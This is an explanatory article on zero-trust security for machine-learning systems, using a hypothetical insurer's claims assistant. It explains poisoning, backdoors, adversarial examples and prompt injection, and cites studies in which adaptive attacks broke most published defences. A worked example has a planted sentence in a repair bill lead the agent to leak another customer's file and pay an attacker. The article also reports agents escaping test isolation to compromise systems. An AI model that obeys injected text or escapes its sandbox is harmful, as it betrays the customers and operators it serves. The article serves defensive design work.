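# Zero-trust assumptions and pre-deployment vulnerability testing for machine-learning systems

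## What zero trust means and which parts of a machine-learning system can be attacked

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which no user, device, program or model is trusted because of its location, and a checkpoint examines every request for data or services. Organisations first adopted it for office networks. Some security practitioners now apply it to machine learning, meaning programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. They follow a general principle called "assume breach", which means assuming that attackers are already inside a system or will eventually get in, and designing it to limit the damage.

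The older approach protects the perimeter of an organisation's network with firewalls, which filter the traffic crossing it. Anyone who logs in on the inside gets access to a broad collection of files and services. An attacker who gets past the perimeter, perhaps with a stolen password, can then move from one machine to the next with little to stop him. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, count this lateral movement among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. The perimeter has also become hard to define, because a firm with home workers and rented cloud servers has no single edge to guard. For example, a firewall at head office does not protect a laptop in a hotel.

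The idea of zero trust is older than its name. The US Department of Defense had already published a strategy called "black core", which shifted the focus from the network perimeter to the security of each transaction, when the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security officers, publicised "de-perimeterisation" in 2004. The forum argued that network location should confer little trust and that one static defence cannot protect a large network. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust". *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026), a preprint without peer review, dates his statement of the principle to 2010. Special Publication 800-207, written by Rose and colleagues and issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then gave the field its standard vocabulary. Zero trust can now be implemented on ordinary corporate networks.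 *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 example systems that NIST built from commercial products with 24 collaborators.

### NIST's definition and its checkpoints

Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate access decisions, one request at a time, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Each decision should follow least privilege, which means giving a component only the permissions its task needs. The premise is that an attacker is already present and that a company's own network deserves no more trust than any other. Permission to use one resource therefore never carries over to another, and logging in once does not authorize a person's later requests.

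Suppose an employee wants to open the personnel database. Software on her laptop forwards the request to a policy administrator, which passes it to a policy engine. The engine grants or refuses the request based on who is asking, whether the laptop has its security updates, how the account normally behaves and recent threat reports, and it logs the decision. If the engine grants the request, the administrator opens a connection through a gate in front of the database, and it can close that connection mid-session. The engine and administrator together are called the policy decision point, and the gate is called the policy enforcement point. Security engineers use the more general term "reference monitor" for a component that permits or refuses each requested action according to a policy. In a machine-learning system, the reference monitor sits outside the model.

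NIST uses an airport to illustrate what Rose and colleagues call an implicit trust zone, an area where everyone is trusted because they have passed a checkpoint. Passengers go through one security check and then share the boarding area with staff and aircrew. The checkpoint cannot apply further policy to people who have already passed it, so the zone should be as small as possible, with the checkpoint close to whatever needs protecting.

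Zero trust has acknowledged limits. An attacker who holds the password and laptop of a real personnel officer may still get into the personnel database, since the officer's account is authorised to use it. Zero trust should then prevent the attacker from moving from that database to the payroll. A compromised policy administrator is worse, because it could open connections that the policy forbids. The decision and enforcement points therefore belong to the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. The rules also suit employees and partners far better than the general public, on whom an organisation cannot impose its internal policies.

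That last limit matters for any machine-learning system that accepts material from strangers. According to *Zero Trust for AI Systems*, SP 800-207 also contains nothing on stored models, the origin of training data, or threats that arise while a model is running. NIST covers those in a separate taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

### A claims assistant

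An insurer might run a claims assistant built from two models. One is an image classifier that sorts photographs of damage and flags those that look doctored. The insurer trained it on photographs from past claims, which investigators had labelled genuine or doctored, and regularly retrains it on newly settled claims. The other is a ready-made large language model from a supplier. It reads customers' emails, looks up their files and can issue small payments. The language model acts through other programs, called tools, and together they make up an agent.

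Vassilev and colleagues would put the classifier under predictive AI and the language model under generative AI. They sort attacks on both by what the attacker wants to break. An availability attack stops the system from being useful to anyone. An integrity attack makes it produce the answer the attacker wants. A privacy attack extracts information the owner meant to keep private. For generative systems they add misuse, where the attacker defeats limits on what the model will help with. They also sort attacks by stage, by what the attacker knows and by what the attacker controls. Control is the most practical of these for a defender, who can go through the system and ask which outsiders can control each part.

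### Data and training

The first such part is the training data. Data poisoning means tampering with that data to change how the resulting model behaves. Crude poisoning makes the model worse on everything, and the insurer would probably notice because accuracy would fall on its ordinary tests. Targeted poisoning is much harder to spot because it changes the model's answers only on a few chosen inputs. An attacker can also poison the data without controlling the labels, as when a claimant supplies photographs that the insurer's investigators then label. Vassilev and colleagues call this clean-label poisoning and regard it as a realistic threat.

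A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. The first published example, from 2017, used a small patch in the corner of some training images, which the classifier learned to associate with a class of the attacker's choosing. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. To plant a backdoor through data and then use it, an attacker needs influence at two moments, over the training set and over the later input. That sounds demanding, but the insurer's customers have both: they send photographs that may end up in the next training set, and they can send more next year. A contractor who trains the model on the insurer's behalf could also insert a backdoor through the training code. (In ordinary software security the same word means a hidden way into a program. The two have nothing technical in common.)

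Poisoning outside the laboratory is rare, since it requires some control over training. In the cases that Vassilev and colleagues list, nothing separated what the public submitted from what the model learned from. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot in 2016 after less than a day of learning from Twitter users. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and a later incident on the malware-scanning service VirusTotal caused one family of ransomware to be misclassified. All three systems kept updating themselves after release, and the insurer's classifier does too, though more slowly.

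### The stored model and the software around it

A trained model consists of a file of numbers, called parameters, and the code needed to load and run them. Someone who can alter that file can change the model's behaviour without touching any data. NIST calls this model poisoning, and the term covers a supplier's model that arrives with malicious code in it. The insurer's ready-made language model is the obvious concern here. As a rough indication of how many models are available, *Zero Trust for AI Systems* cites the more than one million that the model-sharing site Hugging Face reported in September 2024. Reading the code that comes with a model is not enough to show whether the model is sound, because the parameters determine its behaviour.

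The file runs inside a web server, an operating system and many software packages, all of which have the ordinary flaws of software. Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws to traditional security taxonomies. This division is sensible for researchers, but an attacker can use ordinary software flaws as well as those specific to machine learning. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. An exploit is the program, input or series of steps that takes advantage of it. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the people who could fix it do not yet know about, so no fix exists when someone first exploits it. The exposure window is the time during which an attacker can reach a deployed system through a given flaw. It lasts until the operator installs a fix or blocks the route, and with a zero-day some of it passes before any defender knows about the flaw.

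The term "zero-day" fits models less well than it fits software. Everyone in the field knows that image classifiers make mistakes on cleverly altered pictures, but the insurer does not know which alterations will get past its own classifier.

### Inputs

Such an altered picture is an adversarial example: an input that someone has changed so that a model gives the wrong output. Using one against a deployed model is called evasion. The change can be too small for a person to notice. In one classic formulation, an attacker with a photograph *x* looks for the smallest change *δ* that makes the classifier *f* return the answer *t* that he wants:

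minimise ‖*δ*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*

where ‖*δ*‖₂ measures the overall size of the change across all the pixels. For the insurer, *x* is a doctored photograph and *t* is "genuine".

How hard this is depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, he knows the model's design and parameters and can compute which changes help. In a black-box attack, he can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A claimant who filed hundreds of claims would attract attention, so query limits give the insurer some protection. They help less against a third method, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, uses it to create an adversarial example, and submits that example to the insurer once. This can work because examples made for one model often fool another.

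Attackers do evade machine-learning systems in practice, mostly without mathematical optimisation. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020, in connection with unemployment benefits. In a later case, according to US prosecutors, its face check accepted fake driving licences that formed part of a $2.5 million fraud. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, none of which showed signs of the optimisation methods common in the academic literature. An insurer that tested its classifier only against those methods would not be testing for the attacks it is most likely to face.

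The language model has a different weakness, prompt injection, which is text in its input that the model treats as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct prompting, where the attacker is the person using the model, from indirect prompt injection, where the text arrives inside a document or web page that the model processes for someone else. The distinction is less clear for a claims assistant, which can receive both from the same customer. An email the customer wrote is arguably direct prompting, while a repair bill that a garage wrote and the customer only forwarded is indirect injection. The taxonomy lists indirect injection under availability, integrity and privacy, so a hostile repair bill might stall the assistant, corrupt its decision on the claim or extract another customer's details.

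A guardrail is a filter or classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs while the system runs. Whether it helps depends on who is attacking. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works, and it is a much harder test than a collection of old attacks. In red teaming, people or programs test a system by playing the attacker. The results are usually reported as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker succeeds. This rate means little unless the reader also knows whether the attacks were adaptive.

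### Outputs and tools

A model's answers reveal information about the model and its training data. In model extraction, the attacker submits many inputs and uses the answers to learn about the model's design or parameters. The attacker can't make an exact copy, but Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker can build a different model that performs about as well, and that extraction is often only the first step in an attack. An attacker who has a good imitation of the insurer's classifier can study it, as in a white-box attack, before attacking the real one.

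Other attacks try to expose information about the people in the training set. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was part of the training data. Training reduces a model's error on the examples it has seen, so one of the simplest methods is to guess that a record was among them if the model's error on it falls below a threshold, such as the average error on training examples. In a medical study of a rare disease, a correct guess reveals a diagnosis. For the insurer, it might reveal that a named person once made a claim. Property inference targets the data as a whole, such as the share of past claims that investigators had labelled as doctored. Reconstruction goes furthest and is used to try to recover the records themselves.

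Tools let the language model act on a wrong answer. A clerk may still catch the classifier's mistake, but once the language model has issued a payment, the money is gone. Rose and colleagues warned of a version of this problem in 2020, saying that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task that the attacker has no permission to perform. They were writing about programs that administer networks, and they added that such programs often face weaker identity checks than people do.

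A stronger identity check would not protect the claims assistant, though, because when a hostile email leads the language model to request a payment, the request comes from the right program with valid credentials. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish access control, which governs the data a program may see, from action control, which governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them. They move the enforcement point to the tool call. For the insurer, that means checking the payment's amount, its recipient and the claim it belongs to.

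## Why practitioners assume that an AI system will be compromised

An insurer that checks each payment outside the language model needs that safeguard only if somebody manages to fool the model. Many security practitioners expect this to happen, for four reasons. Defences built into models have a poor record, language models have no firm boundary between instructions and data, attackers can try again after each failure, and the software around a model also has flaws. These reasons differ in strength, and the second does not apply to the insurer's image classifier.

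### The record of broken defences

Researchers working on image classifiers learned early to distrust the first results of a new defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed that their defence could withstand a white-box attacker, but offered no mathematical proof.

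Such an attacker usually follows the gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. Seven of the nine defences relied on the gradient being missing, wrong or random. The adversarial examples still existed, and Athalye and colleagues found them by estimating the gradient in other ways. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, while keeping to the limits that each paper had set on the attacker.

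Adversarial training did better. It chooses the model's parameters *θ* to keep the error low on the worst permitted alteration of each training picture:

minimise over *θ* the average of max ℓ(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*), where the maximum runs over every *δ* that changes no pixel value by more than *ε*

Here *x* is a training picture, *y* its correct label and ℓ the model's error. The developer approximates the maximum by repeatedly attacking the model during training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a model trained this way still classified 47% of pictures correctly under attack, while an ordinary model gets about 95% right without an attack. That result is modest, but the attacks did not disprove what the method's inventors had claimed.

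Athalye and colleagues also point out that an attacker needs one method that works, while the defender has to show that no method does.

Seven years later Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same pattern in language models. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get answers that the developer has forbidden. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had used fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated attacks in their tests.

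Three of the defences change the prompt, which is the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks the trusted part, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording that an algorithm has tuned to block harmful requests. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are guardrails that scan the text for attacks. Data Sentinel and MELON run a test whose details are supposedly hidden from the attacker, and check whether the untrusted text disturbs it.

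For each defence, the team picked the attack it thought most likely to succeed. Against agents, it mostly used an automated search in which a language model proposes hostile texts and refines the promising ones. The search had up to 800 tries at each of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles workplace messages, travel bookings and office files. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which AgentDojo's fixed attack and the search each succeeded.

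| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI Detector | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

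Nasr and colleagues highlight the two prompting defences, against which the success rate rose from as little as 1% with the fixed attack to above 95% with the search. However, the 1% comes from Spotlighting on top of MetaSecAlign, a model already specially trained to resist prompt injection. The search also succeeded less often against GPT-5 Mini than the 95% figure suggests. Even so, the GPT-5 Mini results best illustrate how little a fixed attack can reveal, because with no defence at all, the fixed attack never worked and the search worked in three scenarios out of four.

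The remaining defences did no better. Attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign on its own in 96% of scenarios. On other benchmarks, they succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and they bypassed Data Sentinel in every case. Some of the guardrails also made models less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defence and 39% with either Protect AI Detector or PIGuard.

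The team also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked 40 challenges and collectively beat them all. On the 29 scenarios that both the contest and the search covered, the humans collectively succeeded in all of them and the search in 69%. Most individual submissions failed, however. In one challenge, MELON substantially improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's protection against casual attackers, cutting the share of submissions that succeeded from 11.1% to 0.4%.

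The study does not show how hard these attacks would be for a criminal. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power because they wanted to test whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. When they attacked the guardrails, their search had access to each guardrail's confidence score, which an outsider normally wouldn't have. They evaluated each defence in isolation, although they also report getting past several guardrails in combination. They left out designs in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text, since these would have blocked their attack by construction in most scenarios. The poor results therefore apply to defences that depend on a model behaving well under attack, not to enforcement outside the model.

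### No boundary between instructions and data

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which explains why prompt injection is so hard to stop. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, writes that many security professionals compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a comparison he considers dangerous.

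Programs use the language SQL to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker enters a database command in a field meant for something harmless, such as a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the surname separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

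A language model has no separate channels of this kind. It receives the insurer's instructions and the customer's email as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Developers can train the model to prioritize the insurer's instructions, mark the email as data, or scan it for attacks. These measures make the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but David C argues that they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently make one.

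David C prefers the older comparison of a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that an attacker tricks into using them on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He concludes that organisations should manage prompt injection as a residual risk that no product removes, and that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

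For an agent, the line between instructions and data is unclear even in principle. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA, the security firm Gray Swan and three US universities, notes that users often want an agent to follow new instructions it finds while working. A customer who writes "please pay the garage directly" is giving the claims assistant both information and a legitimate request. A system that could perfectly separate instructions from data would still have to decide which requests to honour.

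Nothing in the design of a language model ensures that it will ignore a hostile sentence, but the insurer cannot tell from this argument whether the model will obey one hostile email in ten or one in ten million. David C himself writes only that there is "a good chance" of never having a proper fix. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade separation that relies on the model. The argument does not apply to the image classifier, which takes no instructions, so the case for assuming it will be compromised has to rest on the record of broken defences and the number of attempts an attacker can make.

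### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attack on the claims assistant succeeds with probability *p*, and that one attempt has no effect on the next. An attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attack attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 3,000 attempts, it rises to about 95%. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes the same effect in a contest run by Gray Swan, where only about one chat in 25 produced a violation, but attackers succeeded against every agent.

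The formula is a rough guide, because real attempts are neither equally likely to succeed nor independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for that model, which Anthropic released in 2025. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent and each had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The actual rates were probably lower because some scenarios are much harder than others. Attackers succeed early in the easy scenarios, so most of the later attempts are made in scenarios where the model almost always resists. Whenever *p* varies like this, putting its average into the formula overstates the attacker's chances.

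Attacks often succeed more when the attacker can learn about the defence or from earlier refusals. Nasr and colleagues' search against the MELON defence on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about the defence and in 95% with full knowledge of it. Cisco, which sells security products, compared single prompts with conversations in which the attacker could adjust after each refusal. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that success rose from 2.7% to 24.7% against GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% against Claude Opus 4.6. Against Amazon's Nova Micro, however, it fell from 64.9% to 30.9%, so a model's weakness to one kind of attack is a poor guide to its weakness to the other.

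The insurer can lower the figure by closing accounts that misbehave. Suppose it notices each failed attempt with probability *d* and then blocks the account. The probability that an account succeeds before the insurer blocks it is now *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*), or about 2% if *p* is 0.1% and *d* is 5%. An attacker with 50 such accounts again has a 63% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts therefore remain a problem, but the attacker now needs a new account about every 20 attempts. Getting 50 accounts is much more expensive if each requires an insurance policy in a different name than if each requires only a free email address.

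An attacker can also practise where the insurer isn't watching, because the ready-made language model is sold to other customers and attacks carry over between language models much as they do between image classifiers. Gray Swan retested 2,679 successful attacks on 13 models and found that attacks that had first succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the others 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. The insurer's logs may therefore record far fewer failed attempts than the attacker made.

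### Flaws in the software around the model

An attacker may not need to fool the model to compromise an AI system. OrcaRouter (2026), a company that sells access to language models, collected incidents that others had reported. In one, a flaw in marimo, a programming notebook, led to the theft of an entire internal database in less than two minutes. In another, a misconfigured database exposed about 300 million private messages from a chat application. Attackers can also use malicious model files to attack the computers that load them.

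Many attacks both fool the model and exploit an ordinary mistake. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* covers eleven attacks on real agents and lists excessive permissions as a cause of six. In one case, the programming agent Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one. The paper also describes a 2026 incident with no outside attacker, in which OpenAI's own agents escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure during internal tests and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

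This is the least controversial of the four arguments, and it has little to do with machine learning, since it applies equally to the insurer's website. An agent increases the risk mainly by connecting that ordinary software to emails from strangers and to the payment system.

### Who holds the assumption and who sells products built on it

The assumption varies in strength. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, advises organisations to design their controls on the assumption that systems, accounts and even AI tools may eventually be compromised, according to a Japanese version of its guidance that @IT published in 2026. Microsoft's *New tools and guidance*, from the same year, calls for AI systems that are "resilient to prompt injection, data poisoning, and lateral movement". Microsoft goes further in two presentations, telling readers in one to assume that attackers "can and will successfully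 attack anything" and stating in the other that "breaches are inevitable".

Microsoft sells security software, and *New tools and guidance* ends with an invitation to learn about it. Gartner sells research and advice. The security vendor Forcepoint's *Gartner CISO’s Guide* page offers a Gartner report on zero trust for AI as a free download, a common way to find customers. When Gray Swan (2026) announced $40 million in new funding, it described every AI deployment as "an open attack surface until proven otherwise". The company sells protection for deployed systems and supplies many of the measurements in this field, including tests that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cite when they release models.

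The NCSC has no product to sell, and David C warns readers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection. Some academic researchers have also reported results that were awkward for their own employers. Nasr's co-authors at Google DeepMind helped to show that the search beat Google's Model Armor in 90% of scenarios when Model Armor was protecting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case for expecting some successful attacks therefore does not depend on vendors, although there is much less support for the claim that attackers will succeed against anything.

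### How far model-level defences have improved

Developers now train their models against attackers that improve as the models do. OpenAI built an attacker called GPT-Red, rewarding it for making a model fail and rewarding the defending models for resisting and finishing their task. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of a set of indirect-injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, an older model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained with GPT-Red's help, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and OpenAI found no loss of general ability or increase in needless refusals. This method resembles the repeated attacks that made adversarial training the strongest defence in the 2018 study.

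Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the July 2026 report on the model's tests, compares models on Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect prompt injections. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, notes from the same card that a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time.

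That 3.1% is about sixty times the failure rate OpenAI measured with GPT-Red. The ratio is only a rough comparison, since one test is direct and the other indirect. Still, it fits a warning from Nasr and colleagues that training of this kind protects against the range of attacks used in training. Gray Swan's benchmark is also limited because it uses a fixed set of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and the attacks were not designed against Opus 5.

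Extra safeguards around the model help too. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with them. That is an excellent result, but the sample is small. If the scenarios were a random sample, a true failure rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no failures about one time in 20. VentureBeat reports that in an earlier test of Opus 4.8 as a programming agent, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them.

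Some models are now much easier to compromise than others, so the insurer could cut its risk a great deal by changing supplier. Gray Swan launched a public comparison in late 2026, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists the success rate of prompt injection within 15 attacks as 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

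Nasr and colleagues did not measure the cost of attacks, but some evidence on it exists. The research nonprofit FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a category. It reports in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) that finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It spent more than $14,200 on each of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without finding any. FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques, so a more inventive attacker might do better, and jailbreaks are not prompt injections. Still, a cost estimate is more useful to a defender than knowing only that a defence can be broken.

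For image classifiers there is a stronger reply, called certified robustness. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change *δ* smaller than a stated size *ε* can alter the classifier's answer on a given picture:

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Inside that limit *p* is exactly zero, so making more attempts does not help. Athalye and colleagues left two defences with provable claims out of their study for this reason. The proof does not cover changes larger than *ε*, however. A claimant who pastes a dent onto a photograph of an undamaged car has changed the image by far more than that, so the system's answer is not covered.

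### A prediction and a rule for design

Critics can fairly complain that nobody can refute the claim that a system will "eventually" be compromised. If the system survives for a year, a believer can say that it will be compromised later. The formula for repeated attempts makes the claim look even emptier, since *P* approaches 1 for any fixed *p* above zero if the attacker can keep trying indefinitely. A useful prediction needs a named goal, a type of attacker and a deadline. For example, the insurer could test the claim that "a stranger will get the assistant to issue at least one false payment within twelve months", and might find it wrong.

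Failed attacks can show that the risk is low, but not that it is zero. The software developer Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts on one assistant failed, and he accepts that training has made such attacks much harder. If the attempts had been independent and equally good, 6,000 failures would be strong evidence that *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, was below about 0.05%. They would be weak evidence about how a more skilled attacker would fare, and Willison still advises against using these models where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage. Schneier similarly holds that prevention is impossible in the general case, though blocking in specific cases is getting much better.

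Planning for a compromise can be worthwhile even when one is unlikely. Suppose the insurer estimates a 5% chance of a successful attack this year, and a loss of £2 million if the assistant can make unlimited payments. The expected loss is £100,000. A cap on payments that limited the loss to £20,000 would reduce the expected loss to £1,000, so it would be worth having if it cost less than £99,000 a year. If a better model reduced the chance of a successful attack to 0.1%, the same cap would be worth only £1,980 a year on average. The insurer might still want it, because a company that can absorb a loss of £20,000 may not survive one of £2 million.

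## How to build a system that stays safe when its model is compromised

A payment cap limits the insurer's losses even if the language model misbehaves, because the cap is ordinary code that the model cannot change. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* generalises this idea, arguing that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security outside it, as an operating system does with programs. A program has to request access to a file, and the operating system can refuse. Likewise, an agent's model can propose any action, but separate software decides whether to allow it.

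The paper draws the dividing line at the action boundary, which covers every interface through which the agent reads files, runs commands, uses the network or saves anything for later. The trusted side includes the reference monitor, its policy, the operating system and whatever isolates the agent. An authorised user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can extend it. If the model requests a false payment and the monitor refuses, no security violation has occurred, whether the request came from a hostile email, a backdoor or an honest mistake.

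A £500 payment cap gives the insurer a different kind of assurance from the attack success rates that developers report for their models, because it applies to every email, including ones nobody has thought of testing. But the cap limits only the amount, so if the policy lets the assistant pay anyone, an attacker can still collect £500.

### Four principles and what each one checks

The principles come from decades of work on operating systems. Android, for example, stops one app from directly reading another app's files. Least privilege starts with a list of the permissions a task needs. The system checks each of the agent's requests for a file or tool against this list and grants only those it permits. The claims assistant needs to read the file for the current claim, draft a reply and request a payment, but it doesn't need to search all customers' files.

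Complete mediation means that every request passes through the reference monitor before the system acts on it. The monitor receives the tool's name, the request's details and the agent's identity, checks them against the policy, and permits or refuses the action. This is difficult to achieve because a single forgotten route around the monitor is enough to defeat it. Old permissions can also create such a route. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by agencies from all five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, describes a hypothetical customer-support agent whose permissions are checked only at start-up. An attacker who later compromises one component can keep using the old approval to reach customers' accounts.

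Tamper resistance protects the monitor. The system rejects any request to change the policy, the agent's settings or the logs unless it comes from an administrator outside the agent. This matters more for agents than for most programs because many agents can edit files, and one of those files may contain their own settings. The Five Eyes guidance recommends that agents be unable to change their own privileges or write to logs.

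Information-flow control covers what happens to data after the agent has legitimately read it. The system labels each item with its permitted readers and carries the labels along as the data moves. Suppose a reply *y* draws on items *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and *R*(*x*) is the set of people allowed to read *x*. The monitor may send *y* to a recipient *r* only if

*r* ∈ *R*(*x*₁) ∩ *R*(*x*₂) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*x*ₙ)

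If the assistant has read two customers' files, the monitor blocks it from emailing either customer, because only the insurer's staff are allowed to read both files. Labels can also record how far to trust an item. For example, a label can show that a bank account number came from an email, and the monitor can block payments to that account.

### One email, with and without these measures

Suppose a dishonest garage adds a sentence to a repair bill, telling the assistant to pay £4,000 into a new bank account and send the garage another customer's file. An innocent customer forwards the bill. In the unprotected version of the system, the assistant uses one permanent password for the claims database, the outgoing mail and the payment system. The model treats the sentence as an instruction, so it opens the other customer's file, emails it to the garage and issues the payment. Each system accepts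 the login as valid, and the logs show only an authorised program doing its usual work.

David C of the NCSC recommends a simple rule that would have prevented this, which he credits to an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a language model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to those of that party:

permissions now = permissions of the agent ∩ permissions of the author

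The insurer would never let a garage issue payments or browse claims, so a model reading the garage's bill should not be able to either. If the model reads texts by several authors, it keeps only the permissions that all the authors share.

However, the rule would prevent the assistant from paying any claim if applied strictly, because every claim begins with text from an outsider. The insurer can avoid this problem by dividing the work. One copy of the model reads the bill without any tools and fills in a form with three fields: the claim number, the amount and the garage's registration number. Ordinary code checks that each field has the right format. A second component, which never sees the bill, then requests the payment.

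The monitor checks that the claim is open, the garage is approved, the amount is below the cap, and the money will go to the account already on record. The new account number never reaches the monitor because the form has no field for it. The request for another customer's file also fails because the model reading the bill can't open files.

Separating the bill from the payment system does nothing to detect ordinary insurance fraud, so the garage can still charge £900 for £600 of work. The insurer's image classifier also needs a safeguard, because it may misjudge a photograph. Sending every claim above a certain amount to a human investigator, whatever the classifier decided, limits how much an attacker can gain from a successful adversarial example.

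### CaMeL

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six general designs based on this separation. In the most restrictive, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions. In another, the model chooses all its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. Suppose a user asks an agent of this second kind to read her calendar and email a summary to her boss. A hostile calendar entry cannot make the agent call any further tools, but it can change what the email says.

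In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented CaMeL, which also controls the data that passes between the steps. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which is conventional software that runs a program line by line.

1. The privileged model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted data. It writes the plan as a short program in a restricted version of the language Python.
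2. The interpreter runs the program. When a step requires someone to make sense of untrusted text, such as finding the amount on a bill, it passes the text to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
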